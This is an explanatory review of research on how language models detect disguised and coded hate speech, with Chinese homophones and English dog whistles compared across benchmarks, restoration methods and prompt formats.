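All seven models missed more than 40% of the offensive comments, but they rarely flagged harmless ones. GPT-4o flagged only 6 of the 250 harmless comments, so it was not treating unusual spelling as a sign of abuse. Because the sample has only 250 offensive comments, each recall figure is uncertain by about 6 percentage points either way, and the order of the top three models is not reliable.

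The five models that don't reason before answering missed offensive comments even though their instructions said that the text might contain homophones. When Guo and colleagues asked them to reason step by step, the models caught even fewer, and GPT-4o's recall fell from 44% to 37%. One comment reads literally as "This building is sheltered from the wind" but sounds like "This idiot has gone crazy." GPT-4o analysed the literal sentence, reported no homophones and classified the comment as harmless. Step-by-step reasoning can't help much if the model doesn't identify the other reading. However, the two models trained to reason, o3-mini and QwQ-32B, had the highest F1 scores, by a narrow margin.

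Models did much better on insults shortened to letters, probably because many such abbreviations are now ordinary slang, which models can recognise as words without decoding them.

### Machine-made and user-made disguises compared

Guo and colleagues argue that automatic replacement produces only simple, predictable substitutions. Programs usually look for characters with the same pinyin, whereas people also use looser resemblances and rely on context to make them clear. A program would not produce the boiling-water insult, for example, because its writer built the whole sentence around the pun.

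Automatic replacement can also damage the context. The ToxiCloakCN program changed ordinary words along with insults, which removed clues a reader would use to decode the rest. A writer who wants to be understood has good reason to keep those clues.

Machine-made disguises aren't necessarily easier for models. When Yang and colleagues replaced toxic words with sound-alike characters, GPT-4o and o3-mini each detected 49% of the posts and Qwen2.5 7B detected 53%. On the RedNote comments, the figures were 44% for GPT-4o, 54% for o3-mini and 42% for Qwen2.5 7B. The posts, instructions and definitions differ too much for a precise comparison, but the machine-made disguises were clearly not trivial to detect. Even if a program chooses its replacements predictably, it may produce a string of characters that makes no sense, which is also hard for a model to interpret.

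Machine-made disguises let researchers compare a model's answers to the same post with and without the disguise. Guo and colleagues did not test decoded versions of the RedNote comments, so the models might have missed some of them in plain spelling too. Researchers can also make this comparison with real codes, as Wan and colleagues did by putting those in restaurant reviews back into plain words.

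A program can also produce thousands of examples of each kind of change, while the RedNote collection has only 32 comments that use digits and 29 that mix several devices. Researchers can only collect real comments whose disguises they recognise, and Guo and colleagues dropped comments that were unclear without further context. Their collection may therefore be easier than what a moderator sees.

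### What newer models do

The closest retest on newer models is *SinoGlyphBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, September 2026), which tested 12 models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The researchers took 980 posts from CNTP, STATE ToxiCN and the RedNote collection and changed how some characters looked, but not how they sounded. Two annotators could still identify 99% of the altered characters without any context.

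With the disguises, the share of harmful posts that models missed rose by 6.1 percentage points, and the share of harmless or unclear posts that they flagged rose by 4.7 points. These are averages over all 12 models, some of them small and cheap, so the strongest may do better.

The researchers also marked the words that mattered most for the label, such as an insult or the name of a group, and then altered only those words, only the rest of the post, or both.

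| What the researchers altered | Correct answers that stayed correct |
|---|---|
| Only the surrounding text | 82% |
| Only the key words | 77% |
| Both | 68% |

Altering both raised the share of missed harmful posts by 12.5 percentage points. But models also changed almost a fifth of their correct answers when the insult itself was not disguised. In a smaller, balanced set of posts, warning models about deliberately altered characters raised the share of correct answers that stayed correct by only 1 to 2 percentage points.

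Models were already unsure about many of these posts, so not all of this is a failure to read the disguise. Across all conditions, 24% of correct answers became wrong, but overall accuracy fell by only 5.0 points, so many wrong answers must have become right. People were unsure too, as the two annotators who checked the labels agreed only weakly at first (kappa = 0.33).

The evidence on how recent models handle changed sounds is less direct. Lin and colleagues found that models translated chouxiang slang better when they recognised that it contained a sound-alike, but found no such link for codes based on shape or meaning. The error rates from 2024 and 2025 are probably out of date, but the low scores for homophonic puns in CIBuzzBench suggest that models still have difficulty with sound.

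### Restoring the original word

One remedy is to undo the disguise before judging the post. *Breaking the Cloak!* (Ma, Yu and colleagues, 2025) presents C²TU, a method that does this in two stages without training a model.

1. **Matching.** A "homophone graph" links characters that sound alike, ignoring tones and allowing for common dialect mergers such as *n* and *l*. The program compares each stretch of the post with a lexicon of known toxic words. If every character is linked to the matching character of a toxic word, that word becomes a candidate.
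2. **Filtering.** A language model calculates the probability of the whole sentence as written, P(X), and with the candidate restored, P(X′). The program restores the candidate with the largest value of log P(X′) − log P(X). It then recalculates and continues until no remaining candidate would make the sentence more probable.

Filtering is essential because many innocent words sound like toxic ones. For example, 干净 (gānjìng), "clean", sounds like 杠精 (gàngjīng), an insult for someone who argues for the sake of it. On the sound-altered posts of ToxiCloakCN, matching alone restored 78% of the changed characters, but only 10% of its corrections were right. With filtering, it restored 64%, and 90% of its corrections were right.

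Ma and colleagues also scored whole sentences, counting one as correct only if the program restored every disguised character and changed nothing else. C²TU had an F1 of 70, against 41 for the best competing program, a general Chinese spelling corrector. This automatic scoring marks some valid restorations as wrong, so the gap was smaller when people judged 200 of the results. They accepted 89% of C²TU's sentences and 77% of the spelling corrector's. Replacing C²TU's language model with a newer one, from the Qwen3.5 family, lowered the F1 to 67, so most of the benefit seems to come from the graph and the lexicon.

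The test favours C²TU because a program made the disguises by swapping homophones, and C²TU reverses nearly the same operation. Its lexicon also came from ToxiCN, the source of the posts. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that C²TU can only restore known toxic words, so it would not help with new slang.

They did not measure whether restoration improves the final judgement. In the ToxiCloakCN results, GPT-4o scored 79.6 on plain posts and 72.7 on the sound-altered ones, which suggests that even perfect restoration would add at most about 7 points.

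A simpler aid is to add the post's pinyin to the prompt. Xiao and colleagues got mixed results from this, although they concluded that it made every model worse. With Chinese instructions, the three small models lost 2 to 3 points on sound-altered posts, while GPT-4o gained about one. GPT-4o lost 3 points on plain posts, however. Guo and colleagues tested pinyin on the RedNote comments, where it raised recall from 44% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 52% to 58% for Qwen2.5 32B, with almost no loss of precision. Pinyin apparently helps models capable enough to use it, though both models still missed more than 40% of the offensive comments.

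### Training on disguised posts

Another remedy is to teach a model to give a disguised sentence the same answer as the original. For this purpose, Wu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Chinese Offensive Language Detection with Homophonic Perturbation*, built HED-COLD, a dataset of 10,000 altered sentences from COLD. They took the replacements from the suggestions of Google's Chinese typing software and filtered out sentences whose meaning had changed too much. They then trained models on 7,000 of the altered sentences together with ordinary COLD posts.

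The F1 of Qwen2.5 7B rose from 65 to 88 on the other 3,000 sentences. It also rose from 68 to 85 on plain COLD posts, so much of the improvement was not specific to disguises. BERT, an older kind of language model, started from a better score and gained only 3 points on the altered sentences.

ToxiCloakCN is a fairer test because its posts come from a different source. There, the training raised Qwen2.5 7B's score from 62 to 73 on sound-altered posts. Mistral's score rose from 55 to 72, but the starting score is doubtful because Xiao and colleagues had measured 67 for a Mistral model that they also trained on COLD. From that score, the gain is 5 points instead of 17. Llama 3 8B and Qwen1.5-MoE show the same pattern, with gains of 4 to 5 points over the original results. Training on disguises helps, but probably less than Wu and colleagues report.

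In *MMBERT*, Xue, Dou and colleagues (2025) built a detector that converts each post into synthetic speech and pictures of its words, then combines these with the written characters. This gives the detector information about sound and shape that tokens don't convey. After training on part of ToxiCloakCN, it reached a macro F1 of 95 on posts it had not seen. GPT-4o, which received only a prompt with a few examples, scored between 62 and 69. Adding speech to the text helped the detector more than adding pictures, with scores of 91 and 87 respectively.

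The detector might not do so well elsewhere, because it trained on disguises from the same program that made the test posts. It scored higher on those disguised posts than on the ordinary posts of ToxiCN, where it reached 92, so it may have learned patterns specific to that program as well as the sounds of words. The comparison with other trained detectors is also unreliable, because the F1 reported for BERT is 6 points higher than both its precision and its recall, which is impossible. Neither Wu and colleagues nor Xue and colleagues tested their detectors on the RedNote comments.

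## Do models do better with coded and figurative hate in English?

There is no good evidence that models do better in English. They make many of the same mistakes as in Chinese, and the few studies that test both languages with the same method disagree about which is easier. Their results depend heavily on which datasets they compare. All the models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better in either language.

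### Dog whistles

*From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues, 2023) was the first large test of coded language in English. The researchers compiled a glossary of 340 dog whistles, mostly American, from academic papers, news reports, blogs and online wikis. One is "cosmopolitan", which means "worldly" to most people and "Jewish" to some antisemites.

They then asked GPT-3, an OpenAI model that predates ChatGPT, what the terms meant. They tried 480 forms of the terms with 12 prompts each, and one researcher checked all 5,760 answers by hand. Some prompts defined the term "dog whistle", and some included the word "secretly", as in "secretly means". GPT-3 gave the hidden meaning in 8.5% of answers when the prompt had neither, 29.6% with "secretly" alone, 43.7% with a definition alone and 54.3% with both.

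At least one prompt produced the right answer for 80.3% of the dog whistles, so GPT-3 could evidently identify many meanings that it didn't give with every prompt. But the glossary contains no harmless phrases, so the test can't show whether GPT-3 would also have attributed hidden meanings to them.

GPT-3 gave the hidden meaning in 56.0% of its answers about terms from politics and other offline settings, such as "family values", but in only 29.4% of its answers about terms from the internet. Journalists have been explaining the political phrases for decades, and Mendelsohn and colleagues suspect that GPT-3 may have memorised such explanations. The 29.4% figure is the better comparison for Chinese, where most tests cover internet slang. But GPT-3 is far older than the models in CIBuzzBench, so the two sets of results don't show which language is harder.

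English also has codes based on sound. White supremacists use the question "did you see Kyle?" because "see Kyle" resembles the Nazi slogan "Sieg Heil". In a small trial with five real examples, GPT-4 recognised this message as white supremacist but didn't identify the phrase and invented a false explanation.

In a separate experiment, researchers took 237 hateful sentence templates from HateCheck, a set of English test sentences, and filled them with ordinary group names, slurs or dog whistles. They scored the 7,665 resulting sentences with Perspective, Google's tool for rating toxicity. Sentences with dog whistles got lower toxicity scores on average than those with ordinary group names, although the rest of the sentence was just as hostile. Perspective therefore has the same weakness as the Chinese word lists.

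### The slang of extremist forums

A larger study, *IYKYK* (de Kock, Talat and colleagues, 2025), came out in June 2025. It tested models on the slang of two forums: Incels, where men blame women for their lack of relationships, and Stormfront, a white supremacist site. A statistical method picked out 3,050 candidate words from each forum. Doctoral researchers in sociology then decided which words marked a writer as a member of the group, accepting 1,401 from Incels and 399 from Stormfront. Not all of these are hateful; "gymcel", for instance, has to do with exercise.

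Of seven models that judged the same words, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B did best, with an F1 of 80 for Incels and 64 for Stormfront. The higher Incels score doesn't show that Incels slang is easier, because that list contains far more in-group words. A program that labelled every word as in-group would score 63 for Incels and 23 for Stormfront, so Llama beat it by 17 points on Incels and 41 on Stormfront.

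Incels slang also contains visible clues, because its users build hundreds of words from the same few parts, such as "-cel" and "-maxx". Without the words that contain the most common parts, the best F1 for Incels fell to 71. Someone who has never seen "tallcel" can guess that it comes from this forum, whereas a Chinese homophone may look like any other word.

Models recognise slang more easily than they can define it. Llama 3.3 took "roping", which refers to suicide, to mean forming romantic relationships. Given only the word and a general definition of in-group language, it correctly defined 44.7% of the terms from the Incels forum. With fuller instructions that named the forum, and ten posts that used the word, it got 90.3% right. On Stormfront it got 73.5% right with ten posts. De Kock and colleagues suggest that Stormfront's language is harder to work out from context because it relies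 more on acronyms and symbols.

Example sentences also helped models define new Chinese expressions in CNeo-Bench, so context is useful in both languages. But it can also mislead models, as with "Apache", which refers to a transphobic meme. All ten posts containing the word that Llama was given were about real helicopters.

Developers often remove toxic text from training data, and extremist slang may disappear with it, so models may not handle English slang better just because they were trained on more English. To test the effect of adding such text, the researchers trained a small multilingual model on millions of posts from the two forums. Its macro F1 for rating how radical an English text was rose by up to 5.2 points. The gains in French were smaller, as the researchers expected, because the posts were mostly in English. How well a model handles a community's language seems to depend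 on whether its training data includes that community's posts, and not just on how much English or French text it includes.

### Antisemitic tweets

Detecting ordinary hate speech in English is also far from solved. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Antisemitism*, Patel, Mehta and Blackburn (2025) tested eight open models on 11,315 English tweets. Annotators had labelled 1,953 of them antisemitic under the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance's working definition. The tweets contain open abuse as well as coded language, so the scores don't measure coded hate alone.

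The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, reached an F1 of 66 for antisemitic tweets when prompted to work through five steps, which included checking for sarcasm and coded language and deciding whether the writer was promoting antisemitism or warning about it. The researchers also ran the model 30 times on each tweet and took the majority answer. With simpler prompts, its F1 was 57. Flagging every tweet as antisemitic would give an F1 of 29.

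Patel and colleagues examined 260 tweets that all eight models had misclassified. The largest group, 28%, had an offensive tone or mentioned stereotypes, and it contained most of the false positives. Another 25% were quotations or news reports, 21% were opinions, and only 6% were sarcastic. Some errors came from coincidences of spelling. The models flagged one tweet in which a typo had turned "likes" into an antisemitic slur, and another about the baseball player Kiké Hernández, whose name resembles the same slur.

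Some of the errors may come from the test rather than the models. The annotators could look at images, links and replies, while the models were given only the text. The definition is also controversial, partly because of its examples about Israel, and some answers marked wrong would be right under another definition.

### Figurative hate in two languages

*Sheep's Skin, Wolf's Deeds* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4o often misinterpreted hateful metaphors and that specialised safety models often classified them as harmless.

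*Sledgehammer or Scalpel?* (Wang, Tao and colleagues, August 2026) is the main study to use one method in both Chinese and English. It presents a system called FAID, which sorts posts by the information needed to judge them.

1. **Shallow** posts show their intent on the surface. A small language model classifies them directly.
2. **Targeted** posts refer to a group or event indirectly. One example likens the Atlantic to a cup of bubble tea, an allusion to enslaved people thrown overboard. A large language model writes an explanation of the post, and a small model then classifies the post and explanation together.
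3. **Context-dependent** posts are ambiguous on their own, such as a comment that a woman is "brave" to wear something. A large model infers the missing context with the help of written rules, which it has revised after practising on ten labelled posts.

FAID made similar mistakes in both languages when hostile remarks sounded pleasant. It missed an English comment that someone would "enjoy the new camp facilities", which alludes to the persecution of minorities. It also missed a Chinese comment that a woman was promoted so quickly because she knew how to "communicate" with her male bosses.

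The researchers used two English datasets, SBIC and Latent Hatred, and two Chinese ones, STATE ToxiCN and ProsCons. They ran FAID with five large models and also prompted two models directly, giving each five labelled examples. The table shows F1 for hateful posts.

| System | SBIC (English) | Latent Hatred (English) | STATE ToxiCN (Chinese) | ProsCons (Chinese) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, prompted directly | 76 | 66 | 72 | 80 |
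| Llama 3, prompted directly | 70 | 53 | 57 | 72 |
| FAID with GPT-4 | 82 | 71 | 66 | 82 |
| FAID with DeepSeek-V3 | 79 | 65 | 73 | 91 |
| FAID with Gemini 2.5 | 74 | 64 | 61 | 77 |
| FAID with Qwen2.5 7B | 72 | 65 | 66 | 80 |
| FAID with Llama 3 8B | 69 | 64 | 65 | 73 |

The results don't show whether models do better in English, because four datasets are too few to separate the effect of language from the effect of the dataset. Every system scored higher on SBIC, which is in English, than on STATE ToxiCN, which is in Chinese. But every system also scored lower on Latent Hatred, which is in English, than on ProsCons, which is in Chinese. Scores on two datasets in the same language differed by as much as 18 points.

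Comparing two models on the same posts avoids this problem, since the difficulty is the same for both. In FAID, GPT-4 scored 4 and 7 points higher than DeepSeek-V3 on the English datasets and 7 and 10 points lower on the Chinese ones. This suggests that each model does better in one language than the other, as Wang and colleagues conclude. The size of the effect is uncertain, because FAID's Chinese scores typically varied by more than 4 points between runs.

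FAID also uses separate small models for English and Chinese, which handle the shallow posts without the large model, so its scores don't measure large models alone. The large model in the main experiment also differed by language, with GPT-4 for English and DeepSeek-V3 for Chinese. FAID didn't beat earlier systems on every score, though its abstract reports that it clearly outperforms them. On STATE ToxiCN, it reached an F1 of 73, compared with 81 for AmpleHate, a small model trained on 800 labelled posts.

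### How the share of hateful posts changes the score

Wei and colleagues also used the same method in both languages to test their six code types. They used three models, Baichuan2 13B and two versions of Llama 2 adapted to Chinese. They first prompted the models directly, then trained a simple classifier on the numbers the models compute internally as they process a post. The classifier's F1 averaged 76 on the Chinese posts from ToxiCN and 61 on each of two English datasets.

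F1 depends on how common hateful posts are, so the higher scores for Chinese may not mean that models do better in Chinese. The fourth column of the table shows the F1 of a program that flags every post, calculated from the share of hateful posts in each full dataset.

| Dataset | Language | Hateful posts | F1 from flagging everything | Llama 2 13B, prompted directly | Trained classifier, average |
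|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiCN | Chinese | 50% | 67 | 66 | 76 |
| Latent Hatred | English | 35% | 52 | 33 | 61 |
| ISHate | English | 6% | 12 | 12 | 61 |

Llama did not beat a baseline that ignores the text on either dataset, although it scored 66 in Chinese and only 33 on Latent Hatred. The trained classifier beat that baseline by about the same margin on ToxiCN and Latent Hatred, and by nearly 50 points on ISHate. Subtracting the baseline is only a rough correction, because a high baseline leaves less room for improvement, but it is enough to show that the raw scores don't establish that models do better in Chinese.

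The datasets differ in content too. The researchers counted all the hate speech in ToxiCN as implicit, although many of the posts contain openly abusive words. Latent Hatred consists of tweets from hate groups and their followers, and ISHate combines posts from seven older datasets. So the Chinese task may have been easier for reasons unrelated to the language.

### Matched tests in Mandarin and Singlish

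Researchers can reduce such differences by writing equivalent test sentences in each language. Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues (2026) did this for Southeast Asia in *SEAHateCheck*, which follows the design of HateCheck. Each group of sentences tests one ability, such as recognising a threat or recognising when someone quotes a hateful remark to condemn it. The researchers create the sentences by inserting the names of local groups into shared templates.

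They tested 12 models on their new sentences and on sentences from an earlier benchmark for Singapore, which includes Mandarin and Singlish. Singlish is a colloquial form of English that borrows from other local languages. One template reads "I really cannot *tahan*" followed by the name of a group. *Tahan* is Malay for "endure". They did not test the models in standard English, so Singlish is the nearest comparison.

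The models' F1 scores averaged 70 in Mandarin and 74 in Singlish, and nine of the 12 models did better in Singlish. The best model, OpenAI's o3, scored 83 in both. DeepSeek scored 77 in Singlish and 67 in Mandarin, so a model from a Chinese company doesn't necessarily do better in Chinese.

The Mandarin and Singlish tests are not perfectly matched. Mandarin had 25 kinds of test and Singlish had 27, and some used disguises specific to one language, such as pinyin or split characters. Native speakers also rejected 18% of the Mandarin sentences and 9% of the Singlish ones as unclear, unnatural or wrongly labelled, so the remaining sentences no longer correspond one to one. These mismatches could easily produce a difference of 4 points.

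Further training changed the gap much more. Ng and colleagues trained the nine open models on hate speech datasets, including COLD for Mandarin and two English datasets for Singlish. Before this training, the models scored about 3 points higher in Singlish than in Mandarin. Afterwards, the gap was about 14 points, because seven of the nine models got worse in Mandarin and seven got better in Singlish. The researchers suggest that the Mandarin training posts contained too few of the disguises used in the test. The test sentences were the same before and after, so most of the final gap came from the training and not from any fixed difficulty of Chinese.

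The tests also exposed weaknesses that the models showed across languages. Before the extra training, models reliably recognised threats and slurs, but they often flagged people who quoted hate speech to condemn it, and they had trouble with negation. But most of the sentences are openly hateful or plainly harmless, so the benchmark provides less evidence about coded hate.

### What a fair comparison would need

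Translation can't produce matching examples of coded hate because it rarely preserves the code. A literal translation of the post about 默, "Silence, I really hate it", loses the slur, while one that conveys the hidden meaning makes the slur explicit. Researchers would have to find separate examples in each language and show that they are equally hard.

Researchers could choose English and Chinese terms that are equally hard by asking native speakers who use similar forums to interpret them, then keeping terms that equal shares of each group understand. They would also need the same mix of codes in both languages, because comparing Chinese homophones with English political phrases would confuse the effect of the language with the effect of the code. The test should also include harmless uses of the same expressions.

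The other conditions for a fair comparison are easier to meet. Annotators in both languages should apply the same definition of hate speech and see the same context as the models. The posts should come from similar sites and years, and each model should receive equivalent prompts in both languages. Researchers should report recall and the share of harmless posts that a model flags because, unlike F1, neither figure changes merely because a dataset contains more hateful posts.

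*Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) comes close to matching the tasks across languages. Native speakers adapted the English HateCheck into 36,582 test cases in ten languages, including Mandarin. The cases contrast hateful with harmless content, but because they were adapted from English, they are unlikely to include the codes that Chinese users invent.

*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) instead tests GPT-5.1 on representative samples of posts in several languages. This measures how well a model would handle what people actually post in each language, but a model may score higher in one language because the posts are easier, not because it is better at that language.

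FAID comes closest to comparing equally difficult posts, because three annotators sorted the posts in all four datasets by the information needed to judge them. Among context-dependent posts, its accuracy was 81% on SBIC and 68% on Latent Hatred, compared with 69% on STATE ToxiCN and 91% on ProsCons, so posts in the same category evidently still differ a lot in difficulty. None of the bilingual studies measured how well native speakers do on the same posts. Doing so would show how much of any gap between the languages comes from the posts and how much from the model.

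## How does the form of the question change the answer?

The same model can appear to understand a coded term in one answer format and miss it in another. The format also affects how readily a model flags posts as hateful, so changing the format can increase the share of hateful posts the model catches without making it better at distinguishing them from other posts.

CIBuzzBench includes the term "4000+", which looks like a number but sounds in Chinese like a curse wishing death on someone's whole family. When Wang and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 to explain the term, it correctly described a disguised curse and added that people often use it to evade filters. But in the multiple-choice task it picked the literal translation, "four thousand plus", and when asked for a label, it called the term non-harmful. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.7-Max got both the multiple-choice question and the label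 right.

| Model | Chosen English equivalent | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | "curse your whole family" (correct) | harmful (correct) |
| Qwen3.7-Max | "curse your whole family" (correct) | harmful (correct) |
| GLM-5.2 | "curse your whole family" (correct) | non-harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | "curse word" | non-harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | "four thousand plus" | non-harmful |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | "four thousand plus" | non-harmful |

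Each task had its own prompt, so GPT-5.5 could not use its explanation when it chose a label. Random variation probably did not cause the contradiction, because the researchers set the models to give their most probable answer. The benchmark's averages cover each task separately, so it is unclear how often models contradict themselves like this.

Because all its terms are Chinese, CIBuzzBench can't show whether the format matters more in one language than in the other.

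### Yes or no

A yes-or-no question is easy to score, and it matches the decision a moderator has to make about a post. But hostility is a matter of degree, so the model has to decide how hostile a post must be to count as hate speech. The format of the question can change that threshold, and accuracy scores may not show the change.

In this invented example, a model judges 100 hateful and 100 harmless posts twice. The first time it answers yes or no, and the second time it chooses between A, "hateful", and B, "harmless".

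| | Yes or no | A or B |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts flagged | 55 | 85 |
| Harmless posts flagged | 5 | 35 |
| Accuracy | 75% | 75% |
| Recall | 55% | 85% |
| Precision | 92% | 71% |
| F1 | 69% | 77% |

The model classifies 150 of the 200 posts correctly with either form of the question. With the lettered options, it misses 30 fewer hateful posts but flags 30 more harmless ones than with the yes-or-no question. F1 is higher for the lettered options because it doesn't count harmless posts that are correctly left unflagged. A platform that has people review every flag might also prefer the lettered options, but one that deletes flagged posts automatically might prefer the yes-or-no question.

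Adl Zarabi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness and Limitations of Open-Weight LLMs for Low-Resource Offensive Language*, found a similar shift in Danish. They tested four small open models from 2024 with eleven prompt patterns on Facebook and Reddit comments. Their dataset counts any comment with profanity as offensive, so the scores for detecting offensive language don't measure hate speech detection alone.

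The table compares a plain yes-or-no question with a choice between two lettered options. The test set had 42 offensive and 43 harmless comments. The counts were calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Model | Offensive comments flagged, yes or no | Offensive comments flagged, A or B | Harmless comments flagged, yes or no | Harmless comments flagged, A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 17 | 23 | 7 | 15 |
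| Llama 3.1 8B | 19 | 37 | 22 | about 31 |
| Mistral 7B | 22 | 34 | 19 | about 41 |
| Qwen2 7B | 11 | 23 | 8 | 15 |

Every model caught more offensive comments with lettered options than with a yes-or-no question, but also flagged more harmless ones. Gemma's recall rose from 40% with the yes-or-no question to 55% with the letters, while its accuracy fell from 62% to 60%. Mistral flagged almost every comment when it had to choose a letter.

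Recall also rose and precision fell for all four models on a larger test set with a more natural mix, in which 43 of 329 comments were offensive. Llama's recall went from 65% to 81%, but it flagged roughly 290 of the 329 comments. Only 12% of its flags were right, which is no better than flagging at random.

The test sets are small and the models' answers varied somewhat at random, so the individual figures are rough. A shift in the same direction in four models and two test sets is less likely to be due to chance. The models may have been biased towards one of the letters, which researchers can check by swapping them.

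No prompt pattern was best for every model. On the smaller test set, Llama's F1 ranged from 4 to 67 across the eleven patterns, and Gemma's from 24 to 64. Llama did best with lettered options, while Qwen did best when the prompt asked what kind of act the writer was performing. A ranking of the models could therefore change with the pattern used.

### Choosing among several options

In a longer multiple-choice question, the model only has to recognise the right meaning, and it may do so by ruling out the other options. The score therefore depends on how plausible the wrong options are.

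In CIBuzzBench, models seldom chose phrases that merely shared a topic with the Chinese term. Their wrong answers were more often literal translations or phrases that people use in a similar way. Literal translations were the more common of these two errors for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.7-Max. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro more often chose phrases with a similar use, so GPT-5.5's choice for "4000+" was not typical of its errors. If all the wrong options had merely shared a topic with the term, the models would probably have scored higher without knowing any more Chinese.

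The questions are mostly fair. When three people answered 300 of them, they chose the intended option 95.3% of the time. They agreed less about harm, with a kappa of 0.69 on a separate sample of 400 terms. The models may therefore score lower on labelling harm partly because the question itself is hard.

A model may also favour an option because of its position. Wang and colleagues tested this by shuffling the options in five ways. For five of the six models, the standard deviation of the macro F1 scores was less than 0.7 points. For Claude Opus 4.8, it was 1.8 points with English instructions and 2.4 with Chinese ones. Option order therefore had little effect on most overall scores, though it may have changed more of the individual answers, because newly correct and newly incorrect answers can cancel out in the score.

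Models may wrongly flag harmless texts more often when the prompt doesn't offer "benign" as an answer. In *Evaluating Bias in Chinese Large Language Models across Tasks and Registers*, Zhou (2026) gave four models 80 neutral texts written in an ironic style called yinyang (阴阳), in which a writer mocks a view by pretending to endorse it. The prompt offered only three labels: toxicity, group discrimination and suspected misinformation. The models wrongly flagged 83.6% of the texts. When Zhou added a "benign" option, the rate fell to 60.2%.

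The missing option accounts for part of the problem, but the models still flagged most of the texts when they could have called them benign. The ironic style evidently led them to do so.

Irony also caused errors in Zhou's main classification experiment, which kept the three labels fixed and changed the style of 300 statements. Five models mislabelled 10.9% of the formal versions and 23.5% of the ironic ones. The increase came from the labels for toxicity and group discrimination, and in most errors the models chose a milder label than the correct one. Kimi-K3 was the exception, with an error rate of about 2.7% in every style.

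This experiment tests whether models detect harmful content, a broader category than hate speech. Its error rates for irony are uncertain because people disagreed about the right labels, and requiring a single label hides this disagreement. Outside annotators checked 34 of the ironic statements, and their majority vote matched the research team's label for only 53% of them. The models' error rate on these statements was 28% by the team's labels and 52% by the annotators' majority vote.

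### Replies that a program cannot read

Researchers usually score thousands of replies with a program that looks for an expected answer, such as "yes" or "B". If a model instead repeats the question, refuses to answer or writes something else, the researchers have to decide how to count the reply.

Adl Zarabi and colleagues counted every unreadable reply as "not offensive". An unreadable reply therefore lowers recall when the comment is offensive but counts as correct when the comment is harmless. Unreadable replies made up 21.5% of all the replies they scored as "not offensive".

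The worst format was a sentence with a blank for the model to fill in. Between 86% and 98% of the replies were unreadable, depending on the model. Mistral caught only one of the 42 offensive comments in this format, compared with 22 when it answered yes or no. Because so few replies were readable, the low score barely measures whether Mistral recognised the offensive comments.

For Gemma, 41% of replies to the yes-or-no question were unreadable, compared with 26% when it chose a letter. Its recall may therefore be higher with letters partly because fewer of its replies were unreadable. This can't explain the results for Llama and Mistral, because no more than 3% of their replies were unreadable in either format.

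The researchers also calculated scores from the readable replies alone. Gemma's average macro F1 on the smaller test set rose from 59 to 66, while the other three models gained 2 points or less. But leaving out unreadable replies can overstate the performance of a model that fails to answer the hardest items. It is safer to report the share of unreadable replies alongside both scores.

Training a model on one question format doesn't necessarily help it with others. After the researchers trained Llama to answer yes or no, only 26% of its replies on the smaller test set were readable across all formats. Models trained on multiple-choice or fill-in-the-blank questions did very badly on other formats. Training on questions about the writer's intent or the comment's effect helped more with other formats.

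### Ratings

A rating scale allows a model to give graded answers, such as "agree" or "strongly agree", but someone has to choose a cut-off to turn those ratings into decisions. Two models that rank comments in the same order can still flag different numbers of them at the same cut-off if one gives lower ratings.

In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) studied this with English social media comments. Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, answered ten questions about each comment, on topics from disrespect to genocide. The study compares the models' hate speech ratings with those of people who rated the same collection of comments.

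Sachdeva and Boudol used Rasch measurement theory, a statistical method that separates the hatefulness of a comment from the habits of the rater. For any two neighbouring answers on a scale, the model is:

log(P(more hateful answer) ÷ P(less hateful answer)) = θ − δ − α − τ

- **θ** is the hatefulness of the comment.
- **δ** is the difficulty of the question. Agreeing that a comment calls for genocide takes more than agreeing that it is disrespectful.
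- **α** is the severity of the rater. A rater with a high value needs more convincing before calling a comment hateful.
- **τ** is the threshold for moving from one answer to the next.

Suppose a comment has θ = 2, a question has δ = 0.5 and a step has τ = 0. If a rater has a severity of 0.5, the right-hand side is 1, and the rater has a 73% chance of choosing the more hateful of the two answers. With a severity of 1.5, the right-hand side is 0 and the chance falls to 50%, so a stricter rater tends to rate the same comment as less hateful.

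Scales built from the models' ratings and from people's ratings put the comments in a similar order (correlation 0.92). The models differed from people mainly on the most serious questions, about dehumanisation, violence and genocide, where a comment had to be more hateful before the models agreed. In a wider group of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to have higher severity (correlation 0.52). A cut-off that suits one model may therefore miss many comments with another, even if both rank the comments well.

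The answers on a scale may also fail to form ordered steps. "Strongly agree" should have a higher threshold than "agree", but for the same three serious questions the models' thresholds were in no consistent order. The questionnaire's creators had already reduced the genocide question from five answers to two because the five didn't work for human raters. The models agreed well with one another about violence despite the disordered thresholds, so agreement between raters doesn't prove that a scale works.

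The order of the questions can also affect the answers. Sachdeva and Boudol found that question order affects the ratings of models and people to different degrees. A model's rating may differ depending on whether the question is part of a long questionnaire or asked alone.

### Ratings that measure bias

Zhou also used ratings, but to measure bias, meaning how a model's answer changes when a statement names a different group. A detection test measures whether the model recognises hostility in someone else's words, so a model could do well on one kind of test and badly on the other.

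Zhou tested models on 29 stereotypes about gender, region and occupation in three tasks, each with a scale from 1 to 5. The figures below, derived from the published regression results, show how much higher the models' ratings were for the stereotyped group than for a comparison group.

| Task | Difference between the groups |
|---|---|
| Estimate how many people in society hold the view | 0.80 |
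| Rate the association between the group and the trait | 0.28 |
| Make a recommendation in a decision such as hiring | −0.05 |

The first two tasks give the cleanest comparison because they used identical statements and differed only in the question. The difference between the groups was nearly three times as large when the models estimated public opinion. This doesn't necessarily mean the models were more biased in that task, since a model can report that a prejudice is common without being biased itself.

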